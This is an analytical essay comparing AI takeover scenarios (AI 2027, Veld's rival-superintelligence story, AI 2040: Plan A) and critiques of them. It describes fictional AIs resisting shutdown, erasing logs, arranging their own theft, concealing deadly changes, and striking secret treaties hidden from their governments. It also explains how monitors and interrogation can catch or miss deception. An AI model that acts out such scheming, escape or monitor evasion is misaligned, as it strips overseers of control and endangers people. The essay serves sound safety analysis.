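People could also miss the danger because tests don't reveal it, which is the concern in METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was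 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve. If tests and monitoring don't improve as fast, a company that would never knowingly ignore a warning could still hand important work to a misaligned AI. The OpenAI case makes the committee's October 2027 vote less believable, but METR's review makes it more believable that people would see little clear evidence in the following months and relax. Anthropic did, however, let outsiders examine its argument and publish a critical verdict, which is more scrutiny than OpenBrain's safety cases seem to get from anyone independent of its AIs.

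### Whether people would be defenceless

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the story lets the leading AI acquire almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. The world in the story has cured most diseases by 2029, and Buterin thought that such a civilisation could also clean its air, detect new pathogens quickly and protect people from infection, which would make it much harder to kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

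A possible answer comes from Lifland, who told AXRP that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, the outcome is overdetermined, and the biological weapon is just the method the scenario happens to use. In the story, people would need the misaligned AIs themselves to design and operate any defences against them.

This answer works for 2030 but less well for 2027. Air filters and disease monitoring would still protect people who installed them beforehand and could run them without the leading AI. Other countries and companies might also build defences with their own AIs. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest as a criticism of the passivity of everyone outside the main American and Chinese projects, and it suggests that they could usefully build such defences.

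Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and said that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take very few of such an AI's resources, so even a slight concern for them might lead it to spare them.

### Estimates of the whole path

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) rejects the speed of social change in scenarios like AI 2027. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of AI's effects depends mostly on people and organisations, which change slowly, and they don't assume that automated research leads to superintelligence.

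Lifland expects officials to adopt AI much faster, because those who don't will see colleagues getting far more done. Both views could be right about different offices. A health ministry may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI, but *AI 2027* requires only that a few dozen powerful people start relying on a very good adviser, which they can do without reorganising anything. The criticism applies much more strongly to the special economic zones full of robots.

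In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo said in 2026 that loss of control was more likely than not if the race continued under current conditions, because progress would be too fast and the AIs' work too complex for people to understand.

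These estimates answer different questions, so comparing them directly can be misleading.

| Who | Estimate | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 50% for an Automated Coder by mid-2028 | Timing |
| Redwood Research | Slightly under 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Timing |
| Erdil | About 20% for AI better than any expert, through an intelligence explosion, before 2029 | Timing and speed |
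| Lifland, December 2025 | 30% for less than a year between Automated Coder and superintelligence | Speed |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Over 50% for loss of control if the race continues | Takeover in general |
| Lifland, on AXRP | Under 50% that a misaligned AI kills everyone | What happens after a takeover |

There seems to be no published probability for the treaty route, in which two misaligned AIs settle their differences through an agreement that their governments believe is their own. This route must be less likely than AI takeover in general, because it requires several more things to happen. China needs an AI strong enough to be worth bargaining with, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project found no sign that China had merged its AI companies into one national project, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026. Both countries' AIs must be misaligned, and Lifland was unsure how closely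 one company's success at alignment would match another's. The AIs must also prefer a settlement to a fight, and the governments must sign it.

Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that takeover has a 50% chance, that a takeover has a 30% chance of involving misaligned American and Chinese AIs of comparable strength, that such AIs have a 50% chance of settling, and that a settlement has a 30% chance of being made through a treaty between governments. The whole route then has about a 2% chance. A reader who thinks the scene in 2029 is much more likely than that may be making the same mistake as the forecasters who found an invasion of Poland persuasive.

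Someone who finds the treaty implausible should hardly change their estimate of how likely an AI takeover is. In *AI 2027*, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control by the end of 2027, more than a year before the two governments sign it.

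## A settlement among rival AIs: "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?"

Both AIs that design the treaty in *AI 2027* are misaligned, so neither represents people. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario by Steven Veld that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, gives people a capable AI of their own. It ends with a similar treaty, but humanity survives and is fairly well off.

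Veld changes two premises of AI 2027. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. Agent-4 resists when the government orders its shutdown, whereas in AI 2027's slowdown ending it lets people switch it off. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AI more manipulative than in AI 2027.

### How Agent-4 gets away

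Competition for customers pushes the companies to release powerful agents early. In mid-2027, a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses its medication. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that is rarely triggered. It knows this could cause overdoses but doesn't tell the engineers, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris later uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which is mostly aligned.

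In September, Agent-4 sees that OpenBrain may soon shut it down. Copying itself onto the internet would leave it with few chips and no powerful allies, so it uses its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy. At DeepCent, the copy secretly joins forces with the Chinese AI Deep-1, which is also misaligned, and helps upgrade it into Deep-2. Neither AI can seize power alone, so for now neither gains by betraying the other.

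The safety team's memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it tries to make Elara-3 look suspicious. Human experts still think Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President has OpenBrain terminate every copy. DeepCent freezes its copies too, but by then Agent-4 has sent itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small data centres around the world.

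In November, Agent-4 posts itself across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It offers to help their countries keep up, and says they can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time. The United States responds by offering to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4. Over a dozen countries, including Russia, Brazil and India, decline and start giving Agent-4 low-stakes work.

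They have decent reasons, since the American offer would leave them dependent on the United States, which doesn't promise them access to later models. They don't know that Agent-4 is also assisting hackers and terrorists, partly so that governments will want its help against crime. As tension with Washington rises, many of these governments let Agent-4 choose targets for their drones and missiles. Agent-4 and Deep-2 now put their chance of taking over the world at 10%.

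### Three quarters of space

On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained the lead and is tempted to carry on, but Elara-3 advises a deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 see that they probably won't get the world war they were hoping for, and contact Elara-3 directly.

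Two of the AIs want room to pursue their own alien goals and care little about Earth. The third, Elara-3, wants to protect the people it serves. The three AIs agree on a division.

| Party | What it gets | What it knows about the division |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | 50% of space | Everything |
| Agent-4 | 25% of space | Everything |
| The United States and its allies, through Elara-3 | 25% of space, and Earth | Only the highest levels of the US government know |
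| China and the countries that host Agent-4 | An end to the crisis | Nothing |

The percentages apply only to space beyond Earth, so nobody alive loses three quarters of what they have.

The deal is still strangely generous to the side that would probably have lost a war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had a 10% chance of takeover, so fighting was worth at most a tenth of space to them, but they got three quarters. Veld's explanation is that Elara-3 hates death and destruction and, like the people it represents, would rather accept a smaller share than risk everything. That can be reasonable if, for example, people think a quarter of space is 95% as good as all of it because it is already more than they can imagine using. The deal is then worth 95% as much to them as all of space, while a war they have a 90% chance of winning is worth 90%, before accounting for the deaths it would cause.

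But this explains only why Elara-3 would accept a quarter if it had to. Agent-4 and Deep-2 should have been willing to settle for much less than they got. Perhaps Elara-3 didn't know how poor they thought their chances were.

### Whose agreement the AIs needed

People had the most power in September, before Agent-4 escaped. OpenBrain's researchers were already collecting evidence that it was deceptive, yet it kept its role in the company's security. Removing it from that role would have been a much smaller sacrifice than shutting it down, and would have made the theft much harder to arrange.

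Washington had another clue in early November, when its spies noticed that DeepCent's AI had improved vastly in under two months. China had stolen Agent-2 earlier that year, so another theft was the obvious suspicion.

The governments that took in Agent-4 could have refused, and for a while they could have reversed that decision. They knew American experts had judged it probably misaligned. They also knew it was on the run and needed a host, which gave it a strong motive to say whatever would please them. But they distrusted the United States, and each feared falling behind the others.

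In December, the AIs still need human governments. The new treaty, like the one in AI 2027, relies on an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce it. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run nothing else will take nearly a year. Until then, people must enforce the treaty themselves. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. Foreign inspectors stay in the data centres, while intelligence agencies look for hidden chips, which they hope make up less than 5% of the total. The economy suffers badly, and any large country could wreck the treaty by pulling out.

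The AIs need governments to agree to the arms control treaty, but they have much less need for anyone to agree to the division of space. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division, and the White House sees no better option and accepts. Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't tell their hosts. Even America's closest allies, who were promised votes on some of the most important decisions about AI, apparently don't find out. A handful of Americans give up three quarters of space on everyone's behalf, and they get to decide only because Elara-3 is honest with them. If Elara-3 had kept quiet, the governments would probably have signed the same treaty.

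By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs no longer need anyone's permission.

### Why a fair deal can fall apart

Without Consensus-1, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have good reason to doubt the United States. It has far more chips, so Elara-3 will soon be much stronger than either of them. The United States could promise them three quarters of space, wait a year and then destroy them.

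The political scientist James Fearon described this difficulty among countries in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is so destructive that there is nearly always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a country with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour. Both would do better to divide what they are arguing about roughly 80 to 20 without fighting. Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has an incentive to hide or exaggerate. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal that would benefit them but at least one can't be trusted to keep it.

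Suppose humans and an AI are dividing an income of 100 a year between them for the next ten years. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and would have a 90% chance from next year on. A war costs each side 50, and the winner takes all the income from then on.

| What happens | Humans get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 650 on average | 250 on average |
| A 70:30 split that lasts ten years | 700 | 300 |
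| Peace this year, then whatever the stronger AI will allow | At most 140 | At least 860 |

Both sides prefer the 70:30 split to war. But next year, a war over the remaining 900 would give the humans an average of only 40 (10% of 900, minus 50), so the AI doesn't have to leave them more than that. Even if it gives them all 100 this year, they end up with 140. The humans can foresee this, so they attack now.

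Nobody in this example has misunderstood anything. The AI may intend to keep its promise, but it will have a reason to break it once it is strong. According to Fearon, the weakening side attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an attack later.

In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are losing ground, so they might start a war even though they would probably lose it. This is also why the United States has to stop its own AI progress to get a deal. Fearon points out that a side that is growing stronger can have reason to limit its own strength, since this may save it from being attacked. Switching off the data centres limits American strength for a few months, and after that Consensus-1 acts as the enforcer that countries normally lack.

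Concessions can create the same problem if they change who is stronger. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war. The governments that let Agent-4 aim their missiles took the risk the Finns had refused. They still had the right to shut Agent-4 down, but they had given it a way to make doing so very dangerous.

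### Whether trade could keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that a misaligned AI might keep its bargains with people because it gains more from trade than from war. They start from a game in which humans and an AI each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had.

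They think current law makes this outcome likely. A company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will, so an AI that has different goals from the company's has little to lose. An agreement not to fight wouldn't help, because if one side broke it there might be no court left to sue in. A law against deleting AIs wouldn't help much either, because it would burden people every day and the AI would expect them to repeal it eventually.

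Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack. Courts could also fine an AI that owns property, which might deter it from breaking the law.

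But people would need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein's answer is comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but it makes sense to pay an accountant $300 instead, even if the accountant is slower. In the same way, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to look after its servers. Its robots could do this better, but controlling them would use up computing time. Such trade works only if people don't consume whatever the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of electricity would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

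The 1,667-trade result is also more fragile than it sounds, because Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that the AI cares less about later gains. They write that including it would generally just mean more trades, but this is true only if the effect is tiny. Suppose each trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, perhaps because people attack or have nothing left to offer. The AI can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000, so it does better by attacking.

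A more basic difficulty is that the payoff for attacking stays at 5,000 however long the game lasts, while the gains from trade keep growing. But an AI that won a war could keep inventing things and building factories afterwards. Trade has to yield more than the AI could achieve alone with all the world's resources, which is much harder once robots can do people's work.

Some evidence supports the argument. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite, and an experiment in which giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. But these studies concern people who couldn't easily replace each other. And Germany was Russia's largest trading partner in 1914, yet Fearon notes that fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war.

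Salib and Goldstein admit that peace isn't guaranteed even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, because each side would still attack if it expected the other to. They therefore suggest granting AIs the rights early, while AIs are weak and people gain little by it, because making that sacrifice would be a believable sign of good intentions.

An AI with rights might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed anyone. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, with heavy penalties. They also suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, so that attacking would badly hurt the AI. They argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. But they accept that the delay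 could make the conflict much worse. The rules also depend on people being able to catch an AI that breaks them.

It is hard to say whether such rights would have kept Agent-4 at OpenBrain. A legal income and some chips of its own would have been better than hiding on a cryptocurrency farm. But Agent-4 hoped to control galaxies, which is far more than it could have earned from vaccine contracts. The case for trade is much stronger for AIs with modest ambitions, or with so little chance of winning that a steady income looks attractive.

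### Whether rivals make people safer

Kokotajlo liked Veld's scenario but found the rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he added that such things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. Veld agrees that the treaty could easily have failed, and says he chose to have it hold largely because that version was easier to work out.

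Veld also tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that served many countries. Both ran into problems, and Veld wasn't sure whether these problems reflected the world or only the limits of one author's imagination. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events, so the second appearance of such a treaty is little evidence that one is likely.

One reader objected that the public and the government would never react so competently. The reader thought people would forget four hospital deaths within days, and that it might take 10,000 deaths to change policy. The reader also cited polls that ranked AI as the least important issue. Veld reasons that people will already be angry about losing their jobs, so the deaths will set off a bigger reaction. Even so, it would take much more than public anger for a President to shut down the country's best AI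 in the middle of a race with China.

Another reader wanted Veld to name real companies, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each behave differently if they were in the lead. Those differences matter more in this scenario than in AI 2027, because people do well only if one of the companies builds an aligned AI.

Having several companies makes it more likely that at least one produces an aligned AI, if nothing else changes. If each of three companies has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, although the chance that at least one fails is 97%. But competition may leave each company less time for safety. If it cuts each one's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 27%, slightly below the 30% for a single careful company. These calculations also assume that the companies' chances are independent, which is unlikely because they use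 similar methods. Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project, and says this is partly why Elaris succeeds.

Rivalry between misaligned AIs helps people much less. Agent-4 and Deep-1 start working together almost as soon as they meet, because each would probably end up powerless without the other. A deal among AIs includes people only if at least one of the AIs is on their side. If Elara-3 had been misaligned as well, the three could have divided space among themselves and would have had no reason to leave Earth to anyone.

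Even then, it matters which people the AI serves. Elara-3 serves the United States. In the decades after the treaty, the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Many of their citizens may be glad of this, but nobody mentioned this outcome when their governments signed the treaty.

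## Agreements meant to be safe: the slowdown ending and "AI 2040: Plan A"

People do fairly well in Veld's scenario because one company happens to build an honest AI. The second ending of *AI 2027* and a later work from the same group, *AI 2040: Plan A*, pay more attention to how people could get an honest AI on purpose and check that they had one. In both, people still come to rely on AI for nearly everything, and they agree to it.

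### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, but OpenBrain doesn't switch Agent-4 off immediately because the people who want to race are still powerful. OpenBrain first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share. The copies then have to message each other in English, so weaker AIs can read every message and look for lies. The safety team uses the lies to train a better lie detector.

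OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise. They take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, keep them apart and ask each one the same questions about its research. The versions all answer that the work is too complicated for humans, because that is the easiest lie to settle on without talking. But the researchers know the subject, and when they keep asking about details, the answers start to contradict each other. Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal activity and was hiding this so that it could give its successor its own goals. When OpenBrain's leaders learn this, they shut Agent-4 down.

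Police question suspects separately for the same reason. If two versions have an 80% chance of inventing the same answer to any one question, they have about a 1% chance of matching on all 20 questions (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). The method is less reliable for AIs than for human suspects because copies of one model think alike. If they had a 99% chance of matching on each question, they would match on all 20 about 82% of the time.

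The next model, Safer-1, thinks in English, and OpenBrain doesn't train those thoughts to look nice. As a result, it makes AI research only about 20 times faster, while Agent-4 could make it 70 times faster. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but any serious plotting would show up in its thoughts. Researchers compare the thoughts with the company's written rules, change the training and try again. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned.

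After that the checks get weaker. Safer-3 is harder to read, but researchers find its safety case good enough to let it design Safer-4, a superintelligence. AIs write most of Safer-4's safety case and tests. The safety team knows it wouldn't discover a mistake until too late, and some members beg for more time. But DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain carries on. Because researchers could read Safer-2's thoughts, they have better grounds for trust than anyone had with Agent-5. Trusting Safer-4 is still a gamble, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't endorse much of what people do in this ending.

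### The same treaty with one honest negotiator

By June 2028, AIs are steering the talks between America and China. Safer-4 suspects that China's DeepCent-2 is misaligned, and American diplomats offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that China can run itself, and DeepCent-2 passes them. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has run security at the data centres where the tests took place, but the discussion makes no progress.

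In July, without its government's knowledge, DeepCent-2 tells Safer-4, in a way it could later deny, that it cares nothing for China and would like a share of space. The two AIs divide space according to their strength and write a public treaty as cover.

| | Race ending, 2029 | Slowdown ending, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators | Two misaligned AIs | A misaligned Chinese AI and an aligned American one |
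| Public terms | Both countries end the arms race and use AI peacefully | Peace, on terms that give both countries nearly everything they want |
| Hidden terms | A compromise between the two AIs' goals | Most of space for Safer-4 and the Americans, and the rest for DeepCent-2 |
| Enforcement | Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | Consensus-1 enforces both the public and the hidden terms, whatever anyone orders later |
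| Inspection | Monitors watch each country replace its AI | The same, with new chips that can run only treaty-abiding AIs |
| What American leaders know | The public terms | Everything |
| What Chinese leaders know | The public terms | The public terms |
| Who ends up with power | Consensus-1 | The Oversight Committee, through Safer-4 |

The two treaties would look much the same to the Chinese government. The Americans do better in the second because their own AI tells them what it has agreed to, which the treaty does not require.

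China's leaders get a warning, but it comes from a rival with strong reason to invent one. Better lie detectors wouldn't settle the matter, since neither country would trust a detector built by the other's AIs. In 2030, after years of planning by the AIs, protests break out in China, its AI systems sabotage the government's response, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

American voters know less than the White House does. OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve the public's opinion of AI. When people ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he alludes to a committee of experts, and this mostly satisfies them.

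That committee has 10 to 20 members, all company leaders or officials. Changing the AI's rules requires the full committee's approval, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI. These rules make it hard for one member to seize power secretly but do little to stop all of them from seizing it together. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either return its power to elected bodies or keep it for good.

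### What Plan A asks of the two governments

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its six authors, led by Thomas Larsen and including Kokotajlo and Lifland, call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if left alone, but the two governments delay it until 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the plan year by year. In 2029 the American president proposes a deal and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race. Companies declare their large purchases and sales of AI chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. By the end of the year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Meanwhile, nobody may train new models, though people can keep using existing ones.

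Training resumes in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments buy time by forbidding sudden leaps in AI research. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train AI, while customers' conversations stay private. Other companies and countries can then catch up, so no small group has far better AI than everyone else. The last principle is reversibility, which means that if the deal collapses, the race should restart from roughly where it was before. Otherwise it would restart with ten or a hundred times as many chips and go even faster.

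Under the deal, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country can seize or destroy the other's new chips if the deal fails. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

In 2035, AI matches top human experts in every field and the countries stop making it more capable. Billions of AIs work on alignment, under precautions that don't require them to be trustworthy. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes these precautions in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AIs work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, people monitor their reasoning, and researchers build misaligned models to see what they can do.

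### What people hand over in 2040

Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. The American president and China's leader still decide everyday policy, but AIs control things like the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them if someone attempts a coup or loses their mind.

This would be hard to reverse by design, because an AI can't guard the missiles against a reckless president if the president can dismiss it. In Hamamoto's summary, which goes further, regulators gradually loosen the limits on AI, and institutions and equipment pass to the AIs until humans couldn't shut everything down if they wanted to. Voters may never get to accept or reject the handover as a whole.

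*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice from two of the authors, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, on how a company should hand over its AI research to AI if there is no international deal. They expect companies to drift into a handover as the work becomes too hard for humans to understand, and they think a deliberate, well-planned one would be safer. That seems a good reason for Plan A to have a date and a formal decision too.

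Their test for readiness is what Greenblatt calls the "Basin of Good Deference". The first AIs that people defer to must be aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so. If the first AI has a small flaw, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten generations if each generation halves it, but it grows to about 2.6 times its original size if each makes it 10% worse. People would test only the first generation, when the flaw is equally small in both cases.

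Before 2040, people can extend the pause for as long as alignment remains unsolved. After the handover, the AIs decide how fast to go. Alexander thinks that if the AIs say they need until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that long.

The authors don't present any of this as safe. Hamamoto reports that, in a supplement to the plan, Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A, compared with 25% in an all-out race. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures.

 

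Lifland gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future. His estimates leave about a 30% chance that people avoid a takeover but end up with something worse than they hoped for. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15% and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Five of its authors put the chance of anyone carrying out Plan A at between 3% and 15%.

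### Whether the governments would agree

In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American ones want to ban it. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America accepts one too.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is a bad way to settle disputes between countries that can wreck each other's economies. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, but judging whether a training method is dangerous depends on experts who disagree. A government might therefore destroy its rival's chips over a false alarm, or because it expected to suffer less from the loss than its rival. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that they would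 gladly adopt a better one.

The critic is right that governments would want a procedure before signing. A simple one would keep any new training method banned until both countries' regulators had approved it. Each country could then block the other's profitable ideas out of spite, but a deadlock would leave AI unchanged.

The critic also doubts that China would feel it needs a deal, since it is perhaps eight months behind America in AI and leads in batteries, robots and much else. The author answered that if China catches up, America will have more reason to want a deal. This is fair, although there could also be a long period in which both countries expect to win.

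A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how enforcement might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper, and its AI seems subtly smarter afterwards. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, everyone has copied the technique. The commenter would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, because governments are better at controlling physical objects. One of Plan A's authors thought this might be at least as good as Plan A.

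### Research that inspectors can't see

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The second estimate depends on how efficient AI training becomes. If researchers found a training method that needed a tenth of the computing power, the hidden 1.5% could do what 15% of chips can do today.

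Another commenter on the announcement therefore wants to restrict what researchers may publish, as governments do with nuclear weapons research. The authors prefer openness, because outsiders can't judge whether an AI is safe without knowing how its developers trained it. Openness should also discourage companies from investing in discoveries that rivals can copy. But Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has conceded that slowing such discoveries must depend mostly on regulation.

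### Goals that inspectors can't see

Inspectors can count chips and read training code, but they can't learn an AI's goals that way. Kokotajlo worries most about failures that a misaligned AI hides until it is too late. To address this, Plan A proposes spending years studying AIs that people can still contain.

People could check very little of the resulting research themselves. Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years. If 10,000 human experts spent five years reviewing just ten billion of those, each would have to cover 200,000 years of AI work for every year of their own. People would have to rely on AIs to check other AIs, which works only if the checkers don't have the same fault as the AIs they check or cooperate with them.

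Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares, who expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back away from building superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people wouldn't listen. But he doesn't consider the attempt hopeless, since it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether. A commenter on the post doubts the pause would hold, because millions of expert-level AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years.

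### What the delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would let about 600 million people die, or about 7% of the world's population. Even counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than seven percentage points. Lifland's estimates imply a much larger reduction in the chance of a takeover, though a takeover might not kill everyone.

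The actual loss should be smaller, because expert-level AIs would be curing diseases throughout the 2030s. People who don't expect superintelligence soon would see the plan as imposing heavy controls to prevent something that wasn't going to happen, and Zvi agrees that they should oppose it.

Waiting is also dangerous, because the deal may not last. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the main American–Russian arms treaties held for a few decades. He would like people to finish the work before the deal falls apart.

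### Losing influence under the plan

By 2036–37, 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs. A citizen's dividend, paid from fees on computing power and robots, rises from $45,000 a year in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. People outside the United States get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, so the American payment grows from about 38 to about 111 times theirs. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this gap a concession to political reality.

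Kulveit and colleagues warned that people could lose their influence once governments no longer needed their work, and Plan A leaves most of that problem unsolved. Kokotajlo answers that many companies in many countries would offer equally good AI, with its values open to inspection like the ingredients on a food label. This would make it harder for one company to manipulate an election, but it would give citizens little bargaining power if their government ignored them.

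The plan's reversibility doesn't help here either, because people would lose more by reversing it each year, as with the hospital and its scheduling program. Destroying the new data centres in 2030 would take the race back to about where it started, but by 2037 it would destroy much of the economy and the dividend that nearly everybody lives on.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also warns about surveillance, because governments would have physical access to most of what people ask AI to do. Under the proposed limits, only about one chip in a million would come with a full guarantee that the company kept no record. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, and that Plan A could still work with far more private use. Allowing more private use would be sensible, but the governments running the scheme would have little reason to insist on it.

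### What a safe handover would need

The two scenarios differ about who should hold power, but they rely on similar safeguards.

| Condition | Could people meet it in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Rivals can check that nobody is racing in secret | Partly. About 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres, but some monitoring devices need another year or two, and governments would have to agree to use them |
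| An AI under suspicion has no part in its own security, monitoring or safety case | Yes, if companies accept slower and more expensive work |
| People can follow the AI's reasoning, and nobody trains it to look good | Partly, at some cost in capability |
| Outsiders know how developers train the AI | Yes, if companies give up their secrets |
| Researchers can tell what goals the AI has | No |
| The AI has good judgement where people can't check its answers | Not reliably |
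| People can wait or refuse without ruin | Mostly, but less so as they come to depend on AI |

METR's review of Anthropic found the company's evidence inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment even in today's models, so the fifth condition is still far from being met. The conditions that people could meet now would mostly help them postpone a handover and catch some mistakes. A safe handover would also require the two conditions that nobody yet knows how to meet.
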